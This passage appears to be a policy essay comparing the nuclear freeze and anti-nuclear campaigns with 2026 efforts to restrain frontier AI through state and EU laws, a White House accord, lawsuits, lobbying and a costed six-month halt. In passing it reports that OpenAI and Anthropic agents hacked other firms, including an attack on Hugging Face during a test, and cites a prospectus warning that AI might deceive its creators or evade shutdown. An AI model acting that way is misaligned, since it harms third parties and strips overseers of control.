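The campaign group INFACT, which had earlier organised a boycott of Nestlé over baby formula, began a boycott of GE in 1986. It urged hospitals to buy their scanners elsewhere and claimed that millions of people took part. *Deadly Deception*, its film about GE's nuclear work, won an Academy Award in 1992. That November GE agreed to sell its aerospace business to Martin Marietta for about $3 billion. INFACT declared victory and ended the boycott in 1993.

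GE had other reasons to sell. The Cold War was over, defence budgets were falling and arms makers were merging. The boycott may have made the decision easier, but Martin Marietta took over the neutron generator work as well, so the main result was that the work moved to another company. The government was making much larger cuts in the same years. Contractors had no say when President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons.

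### Who decides about frontier AI

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) count 51 notable AI models that companies built in 2023 and only two that governments built. Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, compares the heads of these companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans say in polls that they are uncomfortable with leaving the decision to one person. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. The same reasoning suggests that the head of an AI company should need someone else's approval before releasing a dangerous model.

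Requiring a second person to approve each release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. An approval rule would have to begin earlier, when a company trains a model or first gives it access to other computers. The head of an AI company also has less power to prevent training than a president has to prevent a launch. A president's decision against a launch binds the whole country, but competitors can still train their own models after one company decides not to.

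### What the new laws require

Legislation can bind all the companies at once. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a company's published plan for finding and reducing severe risks. The European Union has gone further. Its officials have been able to evaluate models themselves and restrict market access since 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

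These laws identify frontier developers mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a company uses to train a model. California's SB 53 also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
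| Who has the strictest duties | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
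| When it applies | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than half an hour. The EU could fine the same company $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

California can also fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, as La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* explains. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable in court, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Neither California's law nor New York's lets an official halt a training run. The EU can keep a model off the European market, but a company could still train it in Texas and use it there.

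Laws also take time. California's governor vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after industry lobbying and traded away its safety and liability provisions. Much now depends on how officials apply the law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to affect AI rules in the rest of the country and abroad.

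### Washington against the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

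The pressure had some effect. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, with thresholds similar to California's. The bill passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

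Fiefia's bill did not keep him from winning the June primary, in which he beat a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back, and he opposes a proposed three-year federal freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The November 2026 midterms improved the prospects for a federal AI law. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting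 it to preserve stricter state laws. Her version would also require companies to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build their successors.

Trahan's Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Trump could veto the bill, and the Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. A business group, Leadership Now Project, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of AI models that carry a catastrophic risk. That would come closer to what advocates want than anything in the state laws, although it would not restrict training. California may again act first. On 18 November it published recommendations that include safety standards and ways for the state to respond to an AI emergency (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

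### Europe's first case

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. The EU had held its new powers for just over two months at the time. Lawyers disputed how far the EU's AI Act reached, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties mostly apply to models on the European market, while the Hugging Face attack mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

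On 6 November, three months after the powers took effect, the office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had filed incident reports but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said that requests for information always come first and that the office could also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

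The EU's record with social media suggests that fines could take years. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the EU has supervised the largest platforms under a separate law since April 2023 and made 20 preliminary findings of a breach, but has fined only three companies. The European Commission says its decisions must survive in court and that it prefers improvements to fines.

The EU has moved faster against a harm that people can easily picture. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

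### Lawsuits, contracts and investors

Lawsuits can hold a company accountable even when no regulator has acted against it. In August 2026 a large social media company agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states and other American jurisdictions, and to change its platform to protect young users, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The maximum payment is 17,100 times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. The company settled only after thousands of teenagers, schools and states had sued.

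Lawsuits work best for harms that have already happened to people who can prove who caused them. The threat of a suit can make a company careful in advance, but it does less to prevent a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but its owners stand to lose only $10 billion on average, because bankruptcy limits their loss. Compulsory insurance would help a little, though no insurer could cover the full amount either.

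A government can also attach conditions to what it buys. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts of $200 million each, according to Common Dreams. Officials can write safety terms into such a contract within months. But a company with $20 billion in annual revenue can refuse the terms, because it would lose only 1% of that revenue, whereas the makers of the MX missile had no other buyer.

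Investors can replace a company's directors, usually at an annual meeting, and can sell their shares in a day. At Meta, however, they can't force a change, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. A listed company must disclose serious risks, and its shareholders may be able to sue if it hides a serious incident. But securities law doesn't require the company to stop once it has disclosed the danger honestly. Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI might deceive its creators or evade orders to shut down, and investors bought the shares anyway.

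### Customers and staff

Customers can leave an AI company quickly. After OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart. A campaign like this can punish one company for a particular decision, but it is a poor way to slow the whole industry because the money goes to a competitor that is also building frontier models. Businesses are also slower to leave than individuals because they have built these models into their own software.

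Staff can stop or delay a project within days if enough of them refuse to work on it, and they can tell outsiders what is happening. Their position is weak partly because of gaps in their legal protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed the group of employees it protects and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. Asking a legislature to widen that group would be a modest request, and the change would make incident reporting more reliable because companies would find it harder to hide what their engineers had seen.

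### Why one company finds it hard to stop alone

Suppose companies A and B must each choose whether to pause or keep building more capable models. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, where higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

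A does better by continuing whether B pauses (4 rather than 3) or continues (1 rather than 0). B faces the same payoffs, so even if neither company is reckless or dishonest, both continue and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to pause together and get 3 each.

A penalty for continuing can change the result. In this example a company always gains 1 by continuing, so a fine worth more than 1, if it were sure to be imposed, would make pausing the better choice whatever the other company did. If regulators caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to be worth more than 2. The state laws of 2026 penalize companies for failing to publish or report, but not for continuing to build.

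The numbers also depend on what the companies' leaders believe. If A thought that winning the race would probably end in disaster for everyone, it might value continuing alone at 2 instead of 4. Pausing would then be its best choice as long as B paused too. A would therefore need a reliable way to know what B was doing, and verification would matter more than fines.

The companies cannot simply agree among themselves to pause. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a prosecutor or a customer's lawyer could see a joint slowdown as such an agreement. A government could permit the slowdown or impose the same limit on all of them.

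### Anthropic's pledge and Amodei's proposal

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the next level of capability. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

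The table helps to explain the change. A company with a long lead can pause for a while and still be ahead, so pausing alone might be worth 2 to it and continuing only 1. Without a lead, pausing alone is worth 0. Anthropic kept its promise for the case where it has a long lead, when a pause would hurt it least. Its critics could reasonably say that the public needs the promise least in that case, because companies are most tempted to skimp on safety in a close race.

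Seven months later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed with the general argument and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

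Zuckerberg was less supportive, suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). In the two-company example, a pause fails if even one company doubts it.

The commitment on evaluators is the easiest of the three for a company to make alone, since it costs little and does not slow the company much. The other two need competitors or governments to act too. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules three days before the essay, which makes sense for a company that would accept a limit if its rivals had to as well. A national law would also replace state laws that the companies might find stricter, so advocates should read the proposed text before they welcome the offer.

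### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration now uses for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent board committee oversees the process.

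Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor or standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace one it finds too strict.

The administration followed up more than sceptics might have expected. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

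On 3 December officials met the signatories and set deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by the same January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord may be slightly more enforceable than it looks. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and has done so against firms that broke their published privacy promises. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored it might face a similar case, if the FTC's chairman wanted to bring one. But the accord doesn't limit how capable a model may be, so even perfect compliance would not slow anyone down.

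### What courts can do to a company and to a state

AI advocates have one large advantage over campaigners against nuclear weapons, because a government can sue, audit and fine a company but can seldom do any of this to a nuclear-armed state. People who lived downwind of the Nevada test site sued the US government, and in 1984 a federal judge found it negligent and awarded damages to several cancer victims or their families. An appeals court threw out the judgment in 1987, ruling that the law protected officials' policy choices about testing. Congress had meanwhile made the government the defendant in suits against the test site's contractors, so victims could not sue those companies instead. Congress finally created a compensation scheme in 1990.

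Lawsuits in international court also failed. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested its largest bombs, brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan accepted the court's jurisdiction in such matters, and in 2016 the court dismissed those three cases without considering the main complaint.

The contractors were sometimes easier to hold to account than the government. In June 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver where the contractor Rockwell made the plutonium cores of American warheads. The government suspended production later that year and never resumed it on the old scale. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. Ordinary pollution law helped close the country's main source of new warhead cores, something the peace movement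 had not managed. The end of the Cold War also made it easier to keep the plant shut.

AI companies are subject to many ordinary laws. OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities. When OpenAI wanted to restructure its business in 2025, the attorneys general used that authority, without needing a new AI law, to obtain a commitment that its safety committee could halt the release of a model. It is unclear whether the committee would ever use this power against a valuable product.

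### If governments become developers or partners

This advantage depends on AI development staying in private hands. American officials have already called for a new Manhattan Project, and in 2024 the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years the US government would start its own project to build advanced AI. It is also plausible that development will stay private. Electricity and computing mostly did despite their enormous military uses, and a government can buy what it needs and keep only the final military application secret.

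Partnership is more likely than ownership, and it has already caused conflict. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use in early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to obtain the company's technology on the government's terms. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), the analyst Ben Thompson argued that Anthropic should expect this. If AI is as powerful as Amodei says, a private firm cannot expect to control how the government uses it, just as a private maker of nuclear weapons could not. An advocate who compares AI to the bomb to win public oversight may therefore help the military remove a company's own restrictions.

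Governments can also come to depend on the companies. In November 2026 Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days after he left, as Lau and colleagues recount. The White House could influence a private company very quickly, and it used that influence to protect the company's chief.

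If the US government built frontier AI itself, campaigners would again have a single target, and Congress could stop a training run by refusing to fund it. But campaigners would also face the secrecy that silenced the atomic scientists, and they could no longer use state law. California can fine OpenAI, but the US Constitution does not let the state regulate a federal laboratory, so the incident reports that SB 53 now requires could stop just as the most capable systems moved out of public view.

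## The commercial value of AI and the cost of restraint

Taxpayers paid the whole cost of American nuclear weapons, so campaigners could argue that a halt would save money. Randall Forsberg, the arms control researcher who wrote the nuclear freeze campaign's founding document in 1980, estimated that a freeze would save the United States and the Soviet Union at least $100 billion each over the decade. She suggested using the money for tax cuts, public services or aid to poor countries.

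The freeze's economic opponents were arms contractors and the districts that depended on them. Rockwell's B-1 nuclear bomber had more than 5,000 subcontractors and suppliers in 48 states, which gave most members of Congress a local reason to protect it. President Carter cancelled the plane in 1977 and Reagan revived it in 1981.

Slowing AI threatens the finances of many more people than cancelling a bomber did. Investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so stopping it frees little public money. Many voters also use AI every week or own shares in the companies that make it.

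### How much money is at stake

The table compares the Manhattan Project with today's AI industry. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) compiles the figures for capital spending, meaning spending on long-lasting things such as data centres and chips. Anthropic's revenue figure comes from its stock-market filing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). OpenAI is still private and publishes no accounts, so its figure comes from an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

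| | Amount | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, to the end of 1945 | $1.9 billion, or roughly $35 billion today | Government records |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, July–September 2026 | Over $210 billion | Company results, unaudited |
| The same companies' plans for all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Audited annual accounts |
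| Anthropic's revenue, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Unaudited |
| OpenAI's revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | Unaudited, from one unnamed person |
| ChatGPT's weekly users, October 2025 | Over 800 million | Altman's own figure, unaudited |

The four technology companies now spend the cost of the Manhattan Project about every 15 days. That comparison understates nuclear spending, because the project paid only for the first few bombs. Stephen Schwartz and colleagues estimated in *Atomic Audit* (1998) that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars. That averages roughly $200 billion a year in today's money, less than a third of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. Some of the companies' spending, such as Amazon's on warehouses, has little to do with AI.

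OpenAI's revenue is the least certain of these figures. In September, Axios reported that the company's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported a much lower figure, unchanged for two months. OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently, so these figures are not a sound basis for ranking them.

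### What a six-month halt would cost

Suppose a government stopped every frontier developer from training new models for six months. Suppose also that a company with Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 kept its existing models running, its customers kept buying at the same rate, and it still had to pay for all the computers it had ordered.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in those six months and spent $2.4 billion on the computing that served its customers. Both the income and that spending would continue if work on new models stopped. The magazine estimates that at least another $5.9 billion of computing went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If all of that were for new models, the company would be paying $5.9 billion for computers it could not use as planned.

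Anthropic could probably put many of the idle research computers to other work. It says its customers want more computing than it can supply, and it earned nearly $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing to serve them. If it used a tenth of the idle computers to serve customers and earned revenue at that rate, they would bring in about $4 billion. It could use some of the rest for safety research and repairs to existing models.

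Lost growth could cost more. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third. If a halt starting on 1 July had stopped all of that growth, the company would have missed $5.4 billion in sales in three months. Assuming that all growth would stop is pessimistic, because new customers also sign up for old models.

Shareholders would lose the most. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion after its first trades in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so buyers were paying mostly for sales they expected later. If a halt lowered those expectations enough to cut the share price by a tenth, shareholders would lose $200 billion on paper, while customers would keep all the services they already had.

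Delaying a halt makes it more expensive. By early November Anthropic had signed about $895 billion of contracts, almost all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year of 30 September. If two thirds of the capacity bought with that $69.8 billion is again for research, a six-month halt would leave about $23 billion worth without its intended use. Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceX's AI business on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it cannot easily leave most of the others.

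Two recent delays suggest that AI companies can afford a short pause. Anthropic disclosed that it had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and its revenue still rose by nearly half that quarter, though it also released a new flagship model in the same quarter. Neither delay shows whether companies could afford a six-month halt across the industry.

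A company that stopped alone would also risk losing customers to its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone. He reads its core plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to competitors if that plan fails.

### Savings that depend on AI shares

Many people who have never paid for a chatbot own part of the industry through a pension. At the end of 2025, seven large technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500, the index that many American retirement funds follow. If news of a halt cut their shares by 20% and other shares held steady, the index would fall by nearly 7%, and someone with $100,000 in such a fund would lose nearly $7,000.

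Anthropic's listing adds more small investors, for whom the company reserved up to 20% of the shares it sold (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other suppliers bought a further $26 billion of its stock privately. A halt could therefore reduce both the suppliers' sales and the value of their stake.

But shareholders don't always want faster spending. At the end of October 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 lost about $1 trillion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the fall to fears about AI spending, which it puts at up to $828 billion for five companies in 2026. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 13% in one day. Alphabet had spent so much that its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus $9.1 billion for the quarter (Business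 Standard, *AI capex boom*, 2026).

These investors were worried about their returns, and few were thinking about loss of control. They might still welcome a limit that applied to every company, since each company could then spend less without falling behind. Advocates who assume that all investors oppose them may be giving up some support. They could also point out that savers are already exposed to a crash that no regulator would have caused. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that House progressives have proposed a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses.

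### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

AI companies still spend fairly little on direct lobbying. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 a year earlier. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $24 million. Election spending has grown much faster, largely through super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

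Two networks of these groups fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Its political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

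Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still uncalled. Public First reported spending more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Those totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The difference in success rates means little because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. An Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS found that, days before the election, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

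The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. OpenAI staff were so angry about the campaign against him that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

The network's spending did not reliably win agreement from the candidates it backed either. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, said after the election that members of Congress would fear voters much more than pro-AI spending. People who use AI every week can still want limits on the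 companies that make it, and two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

Opponents of regulation need much less than a majority, though. A bill has to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a veto, so a donor who wants to block it can succeed by influencing a few senators. The nuclear freeze campaign had the same difficulty when the House passed a freeze resolution in 1983 and the Senate blocked it.

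Public First, which Anthropic funds, also has no real counterpart in the nuclear case, since missile makers did not pay for the nuclear freeze campaign. Anthropic's money gives advocates of regulation a chance to compete, but it leaves them dependent on a company that is racing to build frontier AI. Asking for a limit that Anthropic opposed would test how independent they are.

### The claim that delay costs lives

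In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because better AI would prevent deaths. Nobody could make this argument about warheads, and it may be the most serious moral argument against slowing AI down. Amodei also takes a version of it seriously. When Anthropic went public, he said that his father had died of a disease that later became curable, and that AI could speed up medical progress. In the same message, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make AI systems safe.

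A rough calculation can compare the deaths that a six-month halt to frontier AI development would lead to with the deaths it would prevent. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose frontier AI will eventually prevent 5% of those deaths, and the halt delays all of that progress by six months. About 1.5 million more people would then die. The halt would still save more lives than that in expectation if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8.2 billion people by at least 0.02 percentage points.

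Both sides can dispute these numbers. A sceptic can say that nobody knows whether a halt would lower the risk, and that it might raise it by letting a careless developer catch up. An advocate can say that 1.5 million is much too high, because new medicines spend years in trials and a six-month delay to a language model may delay few of them. A halt on general-purpose frontier models could also exempt specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped win its makers a Nobel Prize in 2024.

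A broader reply is that most of the benefits people get from AI today come from models that already exist. During a halt, doctors could still use them to summarise notes, programmers and students could keep using them too, and businesses would go on learning how to use them. AI Frontiers gives this reply some support, though it is making a different argument. It considers the possibility that freely available models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most business uses, which would make export controls on chips less effective.

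The reply has limits. Claude's existing customers spend about nine times as much on it as they did a year ago, and they are probably paying partly for what the newer models can do. A halt would also delay some future benefits. Advocates have a stronger case if they admit that a halt would sacrifice some benefits and argue that it is still justified.

### Why some communities refuse data centres

Places that received nuclear contracts usually wanted to keep them, because a weapons plant employed thousands of people. A large data centre uses a great deal of electricity but needs few permanent staff after construction. Many communities that might have defended a missile factory therefore have a reason to oppose new data centres.

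Data centres can raise household bills in two ways. A new one may need power lines and substations, and the utility may spread their cost over all its customers. It can also push up the price of electricity if demand grows faster than supply. In June 2026 federal regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that this does not prove Anthropic's contracts have raised anyone's bill.

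Forty-three cities voted in 2026 to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit. Candidates also used the issue in states where companies were building many of them. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after appealing to voters' unease, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so data centres may have added little to either result.

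A city's refusal to host a data centre doesn't stop a company from training a model, because the company can build somewhere else. If enough places refused, AI would become slower and more expensive to develop. But a ban on data centres also blocks the computers that serve existing customers, so it could take away services that a halt on new training would leave in place.

### Whether these allies help with catastrophic risk

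Advocates could also find allies on issues other than data centres. Authors won a $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic in 2025 over its use of pirated books. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Parents worry about chatbots, and many workers worry about their jobs. These people can already organise through unions, lawyers or school meetings. Protests about catastrophic risk are much smaller. One outside Anthropic's offices in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

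The same article describes a dispute over whether to join forces. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will act on AI anyway and that whichever groups organise will shape the law. John Sherman, who campaigns mainly about the risk of extinction, thinks advocates must take "side roads" through jobs, children and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement that took on every issue would eventually drop catastrophic risk. He also worries that a badly run popular campaign could damage what he considers the cause's best assets, its credible experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

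Whether Leicht is right depends partly on how a company can satisfy each group.

| Concern | What could settle it | Would that slow frontier training? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | The company pays for power lines and new generation | Slightly, by raising costs |
| Copyright | Licence fees | Slightly, by raising costs |
| Children | Age checks and limits on chatbots | No |
| Jobs | Retraining, compensation or limits on replacing staff | Only if the limits cut demand for new models |
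| Data centres nearby | Building somewhere else | Only if most places refuse |

Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. If it keeps that promise, it will have removed a fair complaint and can go on training. Leicht therefore has good reason to worry that an alliance could win nearly everything on this list and leave the most dangerous work untouched. But McCoy is probably right that advocates of limits on training are too few to win them alone.

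The campaign against the MX missile had the same problem. Opponents in Utah and Nevada wanted the missile kept off their land, and the government could satisfy them by basing it elsewhere, as it did when it put missiles in existing silos in Wyoming. Lobbyists who opposed the missile itself had to keep pressing Congress after the local fight ended.

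## Simple demands and demands that are hard to define

A coalition holds together more easily when its members all ask for the same thing. In the late 1970s several large American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg persuaded them to ask both countries to stop. She recalled telling activists in December 1979 that with this change "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you" (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*). She told Time that her goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people" (*Thinking About The Unthinkable*).

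### What each part of the freeze was for

Forsberg's institute and three peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. Its demand fits in one sentence, and Forsberg had a reason for nearly every word. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) reprints that sentence in order to attack it. Forsberg asked the United States and the Soviet Union for "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons". The freeze would also cover the missiles that carry them and any new planes built mainly to carry them. The Call described this as a "verifiable first step" towards reducing the arsenals.

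She needed "mutual" because most Americans would not accept falling behind. In a New York Times/CBS News poll, 72% favoured a freeze by both countries, but only 30% did if it might leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger. The figures appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement*, a 1982 collection of press articles. She needed "verifiable" for people who expected the Soviet Union to cheat.

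The three activities were different ways of continuing the arms race. A halt to testing would stop both sides from developing new designs, since neither would rely on a weapon it had never tried. A halt to production would stop them from stockpiling weapons they could deploy quickly if the agreement collapsed. A halt to deployment would block weapons that were nearly ready, such as the American Pershing II missiles bound for Europe. Supporters wanted all three together because earlier treaties had left gaps. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, for example, had moved nuclear tests underground.

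The phrase "first step" was meant for people who thought a freeze did too little, because it would leave tens of thousands of warheads in place. Senator Mark Hatfield, who sponsored the freeze in the Senate, said that nobody could throw a freight train into reverse without stopping it first.

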